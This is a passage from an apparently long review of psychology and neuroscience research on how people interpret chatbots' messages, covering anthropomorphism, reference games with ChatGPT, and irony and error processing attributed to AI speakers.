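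Even a conclusive result about desktop computers would be weak evidence about how people respond to chatbots. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that the original experiments typically involved one session with a computer that followed fixed rules, whereas current chatbots adapt to the user and retain information from earlier exchanges.

Nobody appears to have rerun the politeness experiment with a language model, but researchers have tested related effects. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* repeated most of a 2019 experiment in which a conversational, human-sounding style made people feel more strongly that they were dealing with somebody. The style still had this effect, though the effects were generally smaller. Kleinert and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI-generated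 replies created more closeness than human ones, but only when people thought a human had written them. Labelling the partner as an AI reduced the closeness without removing it. People therefore still respond socially to some extent when they know the partner is a machine, but knowing this changes their response, which is hard to reconcile with a purely mindless reaction.

Petrasch and Jucks (2026), in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, tested whether people assume that a chatbot understands what they themselves understand. They showed 327 students recordings of conversations with ChatGPT's voice mode. In one scenario, a student asks how long the cafeteria will stay open and later says, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria." The cafeteria was open in one version, as the chatbot had said, and shut in the other. The voice was neutral both times. Across six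 such scenarios, participants answered that the chatbot would take the remark as sarcastic 35.8% of the time when events suggested sarcasm, compared with 1.4% when they did not.

Petrasch and Jucks take this as evidence that people treat language models as social partners, because knowing what had happened should not change how people judge an object. But they had no comparison group judging a human listener, so they cannot say whether people credit a chatbot with as much understanding as they would a person. Participants also expected less of the chatbot's reply. They chose between a reply that treated the remark as sarcastic, such as an apology for the wrong information, and one that took it at face value. When the remark was sarcastic, they expected the first only 17.7% of the time.

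### Anthropomorphism as a matter of degree

A different explanation is anthropomorphism, in which people attribute human traits, including thoughts and intentions, to a machine. How much they do this depends on the machine's cues and on the person. Reeves and Nass argued that anthropomorphism is a conscious belief that takes effort to sustain, whereas the social responses they proposed are automatic. The assumption that a helpful teacher chose a chatbot's answers is also a belief, so research on anthropomorphism is more relevant to it than research on politeness toward computers.

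Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, tested how a chatbot's warmth and competence affect the way people see it. Their 115 participants, mostly students, each had 18 exchanges with a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.0. For about half the participants, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show different combinations of low, medium or high warmth and competence. Participants rated it on scales from 1 to 7 after every two exchanges. Going from the lowest to the highest warmth raised ratings of human-likeness by 1.3 points and trust by 0.6. The same change in competence raised trust by 2.3 points but had no clear effect on human-likeness.

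The other participants talked to chatbots that varied in empathy. When the chatbot seemed to share the user's feelings, people rated it as more human but did not trust it more. When it showed that it understood those feelings, ratings of both humanness and trust rose by up to about half a point. People can evidently trust a chatbot's answers without finding it especially human. A friendly tone might make a chatbot seem more like a human teacher, but Kadambi and colleagues did not ask whether people thought the chatbot had chosen its content with them in mind.

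*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison with human partners. It reviews 162 studies in which people dealt with either a human or an artificial partner that performed the task equally well, and combines the results of 146. The artificial partners included chatbots, robots and virtual characters, and some were secretly controlled by a person. The table gives the differences between human and artificial partners, measured in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean the artificial partners scored lower.

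| Response | Machine compared with human partner | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting to the partner, including taking advice | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 |
| Trust shown in behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Perceived competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Responsibility for outcomes | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 |
| Agency | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 |

Agency here means the capacity to act intentionally, which a teacher uses when picking an example. On average, people followed a machine's advice about as readily as a person's but credited the machine with less intention. Their behaviour alone would not have revealed this difference in belief. This is a serious problem for any argument that infers what people think computers are doing from the fact that they treat computers like people.

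However, the average for agency is less informative about chatbots. The gap was 1.25 standard deviations in face-to-face encounters, but only 0.37 when people communicated through a computer. The smaller figure comes from seven studies and is compatible with no gap. The studies appeared between 2003 and 2024, a period mostly before ChatGPT.

Zhou and colleagues found no characteristic of participants that reliably changed how differently people responded to machines and humans. But they compared whole studies, using each study's average age and proportion of women, and such a comparison can easily miss differences between individuals within a study. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that anthropomorphism depends on the person.

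A helpful teacher also needs to mean well. In *Applying social cognition to feedback chatbots* (Brummernhenrich, Paulus and Jucks, 2025), people rated polite feedback as more benevolent than direct feedback, but they rated a chatbot as less benevolent than a human. Zhou and colleagues did not find that people rated machines as less likeable than humans in instructional settings, though only four studies had measured this. Likeability also differs from benevolence, which is the quality that would give a learner reason to expect well-chosen examples.

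### Adjusting to what a computer can do

People also change how they talk to a computer according to how capable they think it is. The classic experiments use pictures with two acceptable names, such as "bus" and "coach". A partner uses one name, and the researchers count how often the participant later uses it too. Wu and Cai (2026) review this work in *A model of rational interlocutors*. Pearson and colleagues (2006) gave people the same computer partner but changed the start-up screen to present it as either basic or advanced. People reused its words more when it was presented as basic. Branigan and colleagues (2011) replicated this result and also found that people matched words more with a supposed computer than with a supposed human.

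In these framing experiments, the partner behaved identically and only its description changed. The usual explanation is that people choose the safer word. A simple program that has used "coach" will certainly recognize it, but might not recognize "bus". On this explanation, people are making allowances for a machine, much as they do for a child or a foreigner, rather than following a script for human conversation regardless of who they are talking to.

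If so, the extra word-matching should disappear as people come to expect more of computers. But *Who Accommodates Whom?* (2026) points out that people may match a computer's words because they classify it as something other than human, in which case they would keep matching its words however fluent it became.

The recent evidence mostly favours the explanation based on ability, though none of it repeats the comparison between basic and advanced systems. Wu and Cai report three findings:

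- Blevins (2026) found that people typing to one company's language models drifted towards the models' words and style about as much as people do with each other.
- Li (2025) had participants speak with the same human assistant, and found that they copied the assistant's sentence structures less when they believed it was artificial.
- Dunn and Cai (2025) looked at unnecessary detail, such as writing "the blue square" when there is only one square. In one of three experiments people included more of it for a supposed computer. In none did they copy their partner's level of detail more when they thought it was a computer.

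The studies measured different aspects of language, and Dunn and Cai think people may copy a level of detail more automatically than a choice of name. The decline is therefore plausible but not firmly established.

In *Perspective Taking Reflects Beliefs About Partner Sophistication*, Loy and Demberg (2023) found a clearer reversal among listeners, who are in the same position as chatbot users. When a partner on the opposite side of a table asks for "the folder on the right", the listener can take this as their own right or the partner's. Duran and colleagues (2011) had found that people were more likely to adopt the partner's viewpoint when they believed the partner was a computer, presumably because they doubted that it could take theirs into account. In two experiments with a similar task, Loy and Demberg found that listeners instead kept to their own viewpoint more with a computer than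 with a human. In a third, listeners did so more with a computer that seemed modern than with one that seemed old and limited.

Loy and Demberg explain their result by suggesting that people now expect a capable computer to do more of the work of making itself understood. A listener who hears "on the right" as "on my right" may be assuming that the computer chose its words to suit the listener's position. This result comes closer to a pedagogical assumption than any other in this line of research, because the listener interprets the message as if its source had considered how the listener would understand it.

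A less flattering explanation is that people may make less effort with a machine, and keeping to their own viewpoint is easier. Zhou and colleagues found that people generally behave less considerately towards artificial partners, by 0.65 of a standard deviation, and they counted adapting less to the partner's perspective as one such behaviour. This could explain the difference between computer and human partners, but it less easily explains the difference between the two computers, because both were machines. Unless people felt sorry for the old computer, they must have been responding to what each computer seemed able to do.

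### From manners to the pedagogical assumption

The politeness experiment came close to testing the pedagogical assumption. Participants heard that a computer was choosing facts to complement their knowledge, which is not far from being told that a teacher had picked them. Someone who believed this and saw no more facts about dating, for instance, might have concluded that the computer had registered them as well informed on the subject. But participants rated only how good the lesson and the scoring had been. To find out how people interpreted the selection, the researchers would have had to tell another group that the facts were chosen at random and ask both groups about the topics the lesson left out.

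A user can be polite to an assistant without having any view about how it chooses its examples. The user can thank it for naming a red mushroom and still think the mushroom was picked at random from those the warning covers. To learn from the mushroom as from a teacher's example, the user must also believe that the assistant chose it because it would help them find the right rule.

To treat a chatbot's answers as if a helpful teacher had chosen them, a user must believe that the chatbot has the relevant information, including what it left out, and that it selects from that information with the learner's needs in view. Wu and Cai separate a partner's knowledge from its "fidelity", or how reliably its words match the intended message. A user might think a chatbot excellent in both respects and still not believe that it picks examples to teach. Whether people think a computer is trying to cooperate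 seems to matter separately. In a study by Peña and colleagues (2023), describing a computer as a collaborator was enough to make people consider its viewpoint as much as a human's.

The extra belief doesn't require anthropomorphism either. Someone certain that a chatbot has no mind might still think its developers trained it to give the most informative examples, and would then be justified in learning from its choices as if a teacher had made them. Low ratings for agency therefore don't show whether people make the pedagogical assumption, nor does politeness.

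Studies of human speakers suggest that listeners stop treating a speaker's choice of words as informative when they don't believe the words were chosen to be helpful. Listeners who hear "pick up the tall cup" normally look for a tall cup with a short one beside it, because otherwise there would be little reason to say "tall". Wu and Cai describe an experiment by Grodner and Sedivy (2011) in which this effect vanished when the speaker reportedly had a language impairment and also misnamed things and added needless detail. The listeners still understood the words.

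The same applies to omissions. In a study by Fairchild and colleagues (2020), a speaker looked into a refrigerator and mentioned the bananas and apples but not the pears. Participants were about twice as likely to attribute the omission to inability rather than unwillingness when the speaker was not a native speaker of the language. A chatbot user who thinks the system may have failed to come up with an item has the same reason not to conclude that the item is unimportant. High expectations of a chatbot's ability would remove that reason, but may not be enough to make users treat an omission as meaningful. In *Capable but not cooperative?* (Mayn, Loy and Demberg, 2024), most participants rated ChatGPT's ability to choose the best message very highly, yet as a group they read less into its messages than into another adult's.

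## The reference game with ChatGPT as the speaker

In a reference game, a speaker sends a short message about one of several objects, and a listener works out which object the speaker means. Psychologists use these games to study implicature, because a listener can draw conclusions from the messages the speaker could have sent but didn't. Mayn and colleagues had people play the listener and told them that the messages came from ChatGPT. The experiment is small and dates from 2023, but it is a more direct test than the work on politeness or word-matching of whether people assume an AI chose its words to be helpful.

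### One message, two red objects

In one of the critical trials, the listener sees a red square, a red circle and a third object that is neither red nor a circle. The message is "red". The listener knows that the speaker can send only "red", "green", "circle" or "triangle", so there is no message for "square" or "blue".

"Red" literally describes both the square and the circle. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else on the screen, while a speaker who meant the square had no better option than "red". A listener who reasons this way will favour the square, which the researchers call the target.

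This game has the same structure as the mushroom problem. The objects correspond to the rules, the message to the example, and the unsent message "circle" to the brown mushrooms, so the same formulas apply. Suppose the listener starts out thinking the square and the circle are equally likely. A literal listener checks only which objects the message is true of, and so gives the square a probability of 0.5.

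Other listeners consider how the speaker chose the message. A speaker who picks at random among the true messages (α = 0) always says "red" for the square, because no other message is true of it, and says "red" half the time for the circle. A listener who hears "red" should therefore give the square a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 1/2), or about 0.67.

A speaker with α = 1 chooses each message in proportion to how strongly a literal listener would believe in the right object after hearing it. For the circle, that belief would be 0.5 after "red" and 1 after "circle", so this speaker says "red" with probability 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 1/3. The listener's belief in the square after hearing "red" is then 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 0.75. As α grows, the speaker says "red" for the circle less often, and the listener's belief in the square approaches 1.

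| How the listener reads the message | Chance of "red" if the speaker means the square | Chance of "red" if the speaker means the circle | Belief in the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literally, ignoring the speaker's choice | – | – | 0.5 |
| As a random true message, α = 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| As a helpful choice, α = 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.75 |
| As always the best choice, very large α | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A listener may also be unsure what kind of speaker they are dealing with. Mayn, Loy and Demberg model this in *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* with a weight λ, the listener's confidence that the speaker always picks the best message instead of a random true one. In this example, the listener should give the square a probability of 2 ÷ (3 − λ). That is 0.8 if they think both kinds of speaker are equally likely, and 0.67 if they are sure the speaker picks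 a random true message. On this model, a listener who gives the square less than 0.67 has either not considered the speaker's options or made a mistake in doing so.

### What the forty participants did

Mayn and colleagues recruited 40 native English speakers online. They briefly described ChatGPT to the participants and showed them its answer to a question about desserts to try in Paris. They explained that ChatGPT 3.5 accepted only text, so it had worked from a written list of the objects and the permitted messages. Participants first took the speaker's place for three practice trials to learn which messages were available. They then completed 24 trials in random order, dividing 100 points among three objects in each trial according to how likely they thought ChatGPT was to mean each one.

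Eight trials were critical ones like the example, and the other 16 were checks. When the message fitted only one object, participants gave that object nearly all the points, which shows that they understood the game and expected ChatGPT's messages to be true.

The figures for human speakers come from an earlier experiment in which Mayn and Demberg used the same game but told listeners that the messages came from another adult or a four-year-old child. After the last trial in each version, participants saw a critical trial again and explained their answer in writing. The researchers then sorted these explanations into types. The table gives the average points for the target in critical trials and the number of people, out of 40, who gave each of the two most common explanations.

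| Supposed speaker | Average points for the target | Reasoned about the unsent message | Guessed between the two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 70.8 | 17 | 16 |
| ChatGPT | 60.4 | 11 | 20 |
| Four-year-old child | 56.8 | 6 | 23 |

The gap of about ten points between ChatGPT and the adult is roughly half a standard deviation and is unlikely to be due to chance. The ChatGPT average is below 67, the least that a listener who reasoned correctly about the speaker would give, so some participants must have read the messages literally. If everybody had given the target either 50 or 100 points, an average of 60.4 would mean that 21% had worked out the implicature, compared with 42% for the adult and 14% for the child. The written explanations give similar proportions, at 28% for ChatGPT, 43% for the adult and 15% for the child.

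People who did work it out were also less sure of themselves when the speaker was ChatGPT than when it was an adult. They gave the target fewer points, though still more than they did when the speaker was a child. Three participants wrote that they doubted whether ChatGPT could do the necessary reasoning. In the human versions, a few people had similar doubts about the child, but those who hedged about the adult mostly thought the adult might have rushed or not paid attention.

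### How solid the comparison is

The study did not randomly assign participants to ChatGPT or a human speaker, because the human data already existed. Many people find the game hard, and *The Dynamics of Pragmatics* (Mayn, 2026), a doctoral dissertation that includes the ChatGPT study, found that people do better at reference games if they are good at logical reasoning and at working out what others think. A group that happened to have fewer such people would score lower with either speaker, and with 40 people that could easily account for part of the gap.

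A reviewer pointed out another problem with the child comparison. In the original cover story, the children were pretending to be scientists sending messages to an alien, so listeners may have been thinking about what an alien would understand. Mayn and colleagues therefore removed the alien, added photographs of a child, and tested 80 people per group. The average for the adult speaker barely changed, at 70.7, but the average for the child rose to 62.2.

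When Mayn compared the ChatGPT results with this larger sample, he or she no longer found evidence that people read ChatGPT's messages differently from a four-year-old's, but the gap between ChatGPT and the adult remained. Two separate samples gave almost the same figure for the adult, which makes it less likely that the original adult group was unusually good at the game. However, only one sample of 40 people has played with ChatGPT.

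### What participants said about ChatGPT's ability

After the game, participants were asked how ChatGPT would choose between saying "green" and "triangle" to point out a green triangle when a blue triangle was also in view. Of the 40 participants, 25 described ruling out the ambiguous message. Others expressed confidence without describing a method, including one who called ChatGPT "a master at this".

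The researchers explained why "green" was the better message only after people had played the game. They then asked how likely it was that ChatGPT could do this kind of reasoning. The average answer was 4.05 on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings had no apparent relationship to how people had played. Most of those who gave ChatGPT the top rating had given the target few points in the game.

Mayn and colleagues consider several explanations for this mismatch. The simplest is that some participants had not thought about the unsent messages until the questionnaire drew their attention to them, so they could not have attributed reasoning about those messages to ChatGPT. This must be part of the answer, because 16 of the 40 people in the adult group also guessed, even though they presumably thought adults were capable of choosing between "red" and "circle".

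The adult group did not answer the questionnaire, but if they had, many of those who guessed would probably have rated an adult's ability highly too. The high rating therefore doesn't show that people are biased against ChatGPT in particular. The finding that needs explaining is that fewer people worked out the implicature when they thought ChatGPT was the speaker.

### Able but not disposed to help

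People may have believed that ChatGPT could choose the most helpful message but doubted that it would. Grice's account requires listeners to presume that the speaker is cooperating, and ability alone gives them no reason to presume this. Other experiments offer some support for this idea. People consider a computer's viewpoint more when told it is a collaborator, and in a study by Dulcinati (2018), people drew more implicatures from a virtual partner on their side in a game than from one competing with them.

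The questionnaire answers fit this explanation poorly. The first question was about how ChatGPT decides which message to send, not what it could do. Most participants answered that it would pick the clearer message, as a cooperative speaker would. They may have formed this view only when they had to imagine the speaker's position, but at that point they did not seem to think ChatGPT was indifferent to being understood.

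Another explanation is that people put less effort into working out what a machine means. Mayn and colleagues suggest that listeners more readily assume another adult has an intention worth discovering, partly because they can imagine themselves in that person's place. People often settle for a rough interpretation unless they have a reason to think harder. On this view, participants stopped at the literal meaning more often with ChatGPT, without having concluded that its choice of message was uninformative. This would account for both the lower points and the high ratings, since the questionnaire would have made people do the thinking they had skipped. Paying people for correct answers could test this, because a gap caused by lack of effort should then shrink.

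Effort may also partly explain why this result differs from Loy and Demberg's finding that listeners expect a modern computer to allow for their viewpoint. The two viewpoints were obvious in their task, whereas the message a speaker didn't send in a reference game is much easier to overlook. Mayn and colleagues add that people may assume engineers built viewpoint-taking into a program for giving spatial directions, whereas ChatGPT had to play an unfamiliar game without preparation. If so, people's assumptions about an AI's choices depend on what they think its makers designed it to do, and they might read more into the examples given by a program sold as a tutor.

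### A message addressed to nobody in particular

Participants only read messages that ChatGPT had supposedly produced earlier for an unnamed "interpreter". Mayn and colleagues think this may have been too indirect for people to assume that ChatGPT was trying to help them. They suggest repeating the game with messages that seem to arrive in real time or that address the participant.

An experiment without AI shows that having a partner can matter. Porrini, Surian and Pouscoulous (2025), in *How speaker cooperation and knowledge prime scalar implicatures*, studied the inference from "some" to "not all", as when someone hears that John ate some of the cookies and concludes that he left a few. Participants had to find a winning card from a description such as "some of the symbols are stars". In the critical trials, one card showed only stars and the other was face down. Participants who took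 "some" literally could choose the visible card, while those who took it to mean "some but not all" had to choose the hidden one.

Of the 195 people in the analysis, 95 believed they were playing with another person and 100 just read the descriptions. The first group drew more implicatures overall. But the supposed partner was also knowledgeable and cooperative, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of having a partner from the effect of having a helpful one.

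Listeners were told that the adult's messages in the reference game came from a participant in a previous experiment, so they were no more personal than ChatGPT's, which weakens this explanation. Indirectness can explain the gap only if it matters more when the speaker is a machine. That could be true, because listeners in these games seem to need a vivid idea of the speaker, and a previous participant is fairly easy to picture. When Mayn and colleagues only mentioned a four-year-old, without the alien or a photograph, the difference between child and adult was too small to be sure of. Participants who had rarely used ChatGPT may have had only a vague idea of what was sending the messages.

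### A program that picks messages at random

Mayn also ran the game with a speaker that had no intentions, a simple computer program called "basic_message_picker". Mayn told participants that the program chose at random from the messages that were true of its object. They practised choosing as the program would, and the instructions contrasted it with ChatGPT to emphasise how basic it was. As the calculation above shows, "red" from this program is still evidence for the square, which should get about 67 points.

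Only one of the 79 people in the analysis answered close to 67 in the first half of the experiment, and only five did in the second. In each half, at least 65% gave the target about 50 points. Between the halves, one group practised ticking every message that was true of each object before dividing the points. They kept doing this in the second half and got 95% of the ticks right, but their answers came no closer to 67.

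An even split would be reasonable if people assumed that the program more often had to describe objects with two available messages. They would then have started out thinking the circle was twice as likely as the square, and "red" would have made the two equally likely. Mayn doubts that many people assumed anything so complicated. More likely, people don't normally weigh up alternatives when there is no intention behind the choice. A few participants did read an intention into the program's messages. They argued that it would have made no sense for the program to choose the ambiguous one, although they had themselves practised random choices a few minutes earlier.

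In both this game and the rectangle game, most people gave the easiest answer. A tight rectangle is the most obvious one to draw, whatever the learner thinks of the informant, and the easiest response to "red" is to split the points between the two red objects. The tasks themselves may therefore explain some of the apparent distrust of ChatGPT, and some of the apparent trust in the rectangle game, where many people drew as if somebody had placed a computer's random points to help them.

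The even split also limits what we can learn from the reference game about how people think an AI chooses. People who believe that ChatGPT picks its words at random, people who have no view about it and people who can't solve the puzzle will all give the target about 50 points. Only the higher scores are informative. They show that some people, perhaps a quarter of the ChatGPT group, treated its choice of message as deliberate without being prompted to.

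### Newer assistants and the word "some"

Mayn and colleagues collected their data in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. Participants rated their experience with it at 2.08 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. People who use an assistant every day may well have firmer expectations of it. In another of Mayn's experiments, listeners heard from two speakers, one of whom chose messages better than the other. As the game went on, listeners became surer of their interpretations with the better speaker and less sure with the worse one. Regular users could learn about a chatbot's wording in the same way, although everyday conversations give them fewer chances to check what an ambiguous answer meant.

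Nobody seems to have published a replication of the ChatGPT game with a current assistant. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports the closest recent experiment, but it tests a different skill, which is settling with a partner on shared, shorter ways of describing things. People played a communication game with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers also tried a version of GPT-5 instructed to use analogies, write very briefly and shorten its descriptions as the game went on. Pairs that included this version wrote messages no longer than those of human pairs, and 59% of the people who played with it thought it was human. Even so, human partners scored better on every question in the exit survey.

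Many participants mistook this version of GPT-5 for a person, so their lower ratings of it probably reflect how it played more than what they believed about AI. The experiment suggests that people can find a current model a worse partner than a human. It doesn't show whether they infer less from its choice of words than from a person's. Testing that would take a framing experiment.

*Implicature in Interaction* (2025) summarizes earlier research as showing that people interpret implicatures differently depending on whether they see an AI as autonomous or as a tool. This fits the idea that listeners look for intentions only where they expect to find them, but the summary is one line long and doesn't include the size of the difference.

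The word "some" would make a good test for AI speakers, because it is closer to ordinary conversation than a game with no word for "square". The speaker in a reference game always knows which object they mean, so a listener only has to decide whether they chose the message well. But to infer "not all" from "some", a listener must also believe that the speaker knows about the rest. If an assistant answers that some of the brown mushrooms are safe to eat, only a user who trusts its knowledge has reason to conclude that others are not.

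Wu and Cai conjecture that people see artificial partners as nearly flawless in their wording but unreliable about facts, because language models' factual errors have been publicized. If so, people should draw the "not all" inference less often from an assistant than from a well-informed person, even if they consider the assistant just as helpful. The conjecture does not explain the ChatGPT result, since the reference game required no knowledge of the world.

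Wu and Cai describe a study by Fairchild and Papafragou (2018) in which people rated statements such as "some people have noses with two nostrils". They found the statements more sensible when they thought a non-native speaker had written them, presumably because they no longer took "some" as a deliberate choice over "all". Researchers could attribute the same sentences to an AI assistant to see whether people make similar allowances for it.

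The card game could also be played with an assistant as the partner. The experimenter would need to tell participants that the assistant had seen both cards. Otherwise, if a participant chose the visible card, the experimenter could not tell whether the participant doubted what the assistant knew or doubted that it was trying to help.

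## Irony, puns and errors attributed to an AI

To solve the reference game, people had to think of a message the speaker hadn't sent, which many find hard whoever the speaker is. Irony also depends on whether the speaker chose the words deliberately, but adults deal with it every day. Suppose someone says they have eaten fried chicken all day and a friend replies, "You eat so healthily!" The friend is either teasing or has misunderstood. The words are the same either way, so a listener who hears irony must believe that the speaker knew the praise didn't fit and gave it anyway.

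### The same remarks from a person and an AI

Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, tested whether people think an AI means to be ironic. The "intentional stance" is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining behaviour by beliefs and aims instead of by mechanism. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the stance is a strategy for making predictions, and that people can adopt it towards a chatbot without thinking it really has beliefs. *LLMorphism* (2026) argues that people may be especially inclined to take this stance towards language models, because for most of history only people produced fluent, responsive language.

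The researchers analysed data from 59 native Mandarin speakers with an average age of 23. They told 30 that they would read short dialogues between two people, and the other 29 that the second speaker was an AI companion developed in the lab. Both groups read the same kinds of dialogue, all prepared in advance. Each reply had two possible lead-ins. For example, "You eat so healthily!" was ironic after a day of fried chicken and literal after a day of salad. Every participant read 40 ironic dialogues, 40 literal ones and 80 neutral ones. A separate group of 20 people had rated the ironic versions 6.59 for irony on a scale from 1 to 7, and the literal versions 1.59.

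Afterwards, participants judged whether each reply fitted the statement before it. If they thought it didn't, they classified it as irony, misunderstanding, politeness or something else. They chose irony 842 times and misunderstanding 177 times for the human speaker, compared with 634 and 455 times for the AI. Counting only these two options, irony made up 83% of the judgments for the human and 58% for the AI.

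Rao and colleagues call people's intentional stance towards the AI partial because the result lies between two predictions. If people took a full stance, the two speakers should have had similar figures, and if they took none, misunderstanding should have been the usual explanation for the AI's remarks. In *Do people understand irony from computers?* (Utsumi, Watanabe and Wakayama, 2013), people had rated a computer's irony about as ironic and intentional as a human's. Rao and colleagues suggest that those participants were applying human conventions without thinking or crediting the programmer. The task may matter too, since listing "misunderstanding" as a possible explanation reminds people that the speaker could have made a mistake.

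Two features of the experiment could have exaggerated the gap. First, the AI group rated AI on scales such as "artificial" to "genuine" before reading the dialogues, which may have made them think harder about what a machine can mean. The other group rated AI afterwards, so that the questions would not make them suspicious about the human speaker. Second, as in the reference game, participants read messages addressed to somebody else.

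### Brain responses to irony

While participants read, electrodes on the scalp recorded their brains' electrical activity. The researchers compared the voltage after the key word, such as "healthily", in ironic and literal dialogues. The P200 is a rise in voltage about 200 milliseconds after a word appears, which researchers associate with early processing of meaning and noticing that something doesn't fit. The P600 is a later rise that starts about half a second after the word. In studies of irony, researchers take it to reflect the effort of rejecting the literal meaning and working out an intended one.

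Irony raised the P200 by 0.50 microvolts when participants thought the speaker was human and by 0.21 when they thought it was an AI. It raised the P600 by 0.62 and 0.35 microvolts, respectively. Rao and colleagues conclude that people put less effort into finding an intention behind an AI's remark.

Neither the P200 nor the P600 measures that directly. A P600 can also follow grammatical errors, which nobody intends. In an earlier study of human speakers, the P200 was larger when a remark suited the speaker's usual style, such as irony from someone who was often ironic. The smaller P200 for the AI might therefore mean only that participants didn't expect it to be ironic.

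The differences within the AI group are even harder to interpret. Participants who thought AI more sincere had smaller P200 and P600 effects. If a small P600 means that people attribute less intention to a machine, these participants should have had larger ones, closer to those of the human group. Rao and colleagues suggest that a good opinion of AI makes its irony easier to understand, so the brain needs to do less processing. They therefore take a small response to mean that people search less for an intention when they compare the two groups, but that people find one more easily when they compare participants within the AI group. An earlier version of the paper described the opposite relationship, with larger responses in participants who thought AI more sincere, which would have fitted the main interpretation better.

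The relationship with sincerity is also weak evidence. The analysis used about 130,000 readings from individual electrodes and trials, but the relationship rests on a comparison between only 29 people. The judgments of irony are a better guide to what people thought than the voltages are.

### Puns

People may not think less of an AI's wit in general. *A funny companion* (Rao, Wu and Cai, 2025) analysed data from 57 Mandarin speakers who believed a chatbot or another person was sending them riddles. Those in the chatbot group first chatted with GPT-4 for three minutes. In one riddle, the clue was that a turtle's heart is shaped like an arrow. The answer was a four-character idiom about longing to go home, in which the word for "return" sounds like "turtle". In the control version, the clue described a strong wish to go home, so the same idiom was an ordinary answer. Participants had up to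 ten seconds to guess before the answer appeared.

On a five-point scale, participants rated the puns 1.94 points funnier than the controls when they came from the chatbot and 1.63 points funnier when they came from a person. The difference between the two sources was not statistically significant.

The brain responses did differ. The N400, a dip in voltage about 400 milliseconds after a word, is deeper when the word is unexpected or hard to fit into its context. Puns deepened it by 1.31 microvolts when they came from a person but by only 0.26 when they came from the chatbot. A slower rise in voltage, which researchers associate with emotion and evaluation, began about a second after the answer. It was larger for the chatbot, at 2.68 microvolts, than for the person, at 0.27. Rao and colleagues think participants expected little of the chatbot at first and then were struck by its mastery of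 wordplay that depends on knowing the culture.

Another of their explanations is that people may give feedback less weight when they think its source is less competent. The answers also served as feedback, because participants had already made a guess. If this explanation is right, people would revise their beliefs less after a correction from an AI than after one from a person. But the experiment measured reactions to answers, not what anyone learned from them.

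### Implausible words and bad grammar

The unexpected words in Rao, Wu and Cai (2024), *Comprehending semantic and syntactic anomalies from an LLM versus human interlocutor*, had no hidden meaning. In one experiment, 58 people read sentences that they believed either a language model or a person had produced. Some contained an implausible word, as if somebody had written "set the moon" instead of "set the clock". The N400 effect was 1.13 microvolts when readers thought a person had made the error and 0.57 when they thought a language model had. The P600 effect was larger for the language model, at 1.75 microvolts compared with 0.94.

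Readers who thought language models had more humanlike knowledge responded to these errors more as they would to a person's, with a larger N400 and a smaller P600. This suggests that the difference depended at least partly on what people believed the model knew, not just on the label "AI".

In the other experiment, 56 people read sentences with tense errors, like "Tomorrow, Xiaoming ate a hamburger". These errors produced a P600 effect of 0.87 microvolts when readers attributed them to a language model and almost none when they attributed them to a person. The researchers suggest that people expect a language model's grammar to be excellent, and so work harder to make sense of its errors. However, the difference between the groups was only marginally significant. Oddly, the errors attributed to a person also had almost no effect, even though grammatical errors usually produce a P600.

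The result for implausible words has some independent support. Chládková, Svoboda and Filip (2026), in *Who Wrote the Story?*, gave 38 Czech speakers two stories resembling fairy tales, both written by people but one supposedly by an AI. A quarter of the sentences ended in a word that didn't fit, and these words produced a smaller N400 in the story that readers attributed to the AI. Each person read both stories, so the result can't come from differences between two groups of readers.

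### Fidelity and knowledge

Wu and Cai try to explain most of these findings with what they call the rational interlocutor model. In this model, a listener who hears an utterance u looks for the message m that the speaker most probably meant:

P(m | u) ∝ P(u | m) × P(m)

This is the formula for learning from a teacher, with the message in place of the rule and the utterance in place of the example. The first term on the right is the chance that this speaker would express m in these words, and the second is the chance that this speaker would mean m at all. The listener has a separate belief about the speaker for each term:

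P(u | m) = Φ × (usual wording for m) + (1 − Φ) × (any wording)

P(m) = Λ × (what a knowledgeable speaker would mean) + (1 − Λ) × (any message)

Φ is the speaker's fidelity. At 0.9, nine utterances in ten are close to the usual wording, and the tenth could be anything. Λ, the speaker's knowledge, works the same way for messages. Another parameter, identity, sets what is usual for the speaker. For example, a listener expects "bonnet" to mean part of a car if the speaker is British and a hat if the speaker is American.

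Wu and Cai conjecture that people trust a language model's wording but doubt its facts, which amounts to giving it high fidelity and low knowledge. Such people would be much more surprised by a grammatical error from the model than by an implausible statement.

The table gives the results of their equations, using the values they assume for several kinds of speaker. Surprise here is the negative logarithm of an outcome's probability. The last two columns show how much more surprising an error is from each kind of speaker than the same error from an adult native speaker.

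| Speaker | Fidelity Φ | Knowledge Λ | Surprise at bad grammar | Surprise at implausible content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult native speaker | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adult second-language speaker | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Child | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Language model, low estimate of knowledge | 0.97 | 0.25 | 1.30 | 0.28 |
| Language model, high estimate of knowledge | 0.97 | 0.93 | 1.30 | 1.25 |

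Wu and Cai chose these values to illustrate the model and did not measure them, so only the directions count as predictions. The last row shows their prediction for the future. People respond less to implausible content from a language model than from a person, and this difference should shrink as they come to think that models know more. If they decide that a model knows more than an adult native speaker, implausible content should surprise them more from the model than from a person.

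The Hong Kong group had presented its results on implausible words by October 2024, so those results reflect beliefs about fairly early systems. The Czech researchers still reported a smaller response in September 2026, but they used a different language and different texts, so comparing the two studies can't show whether the gap has narrowed.

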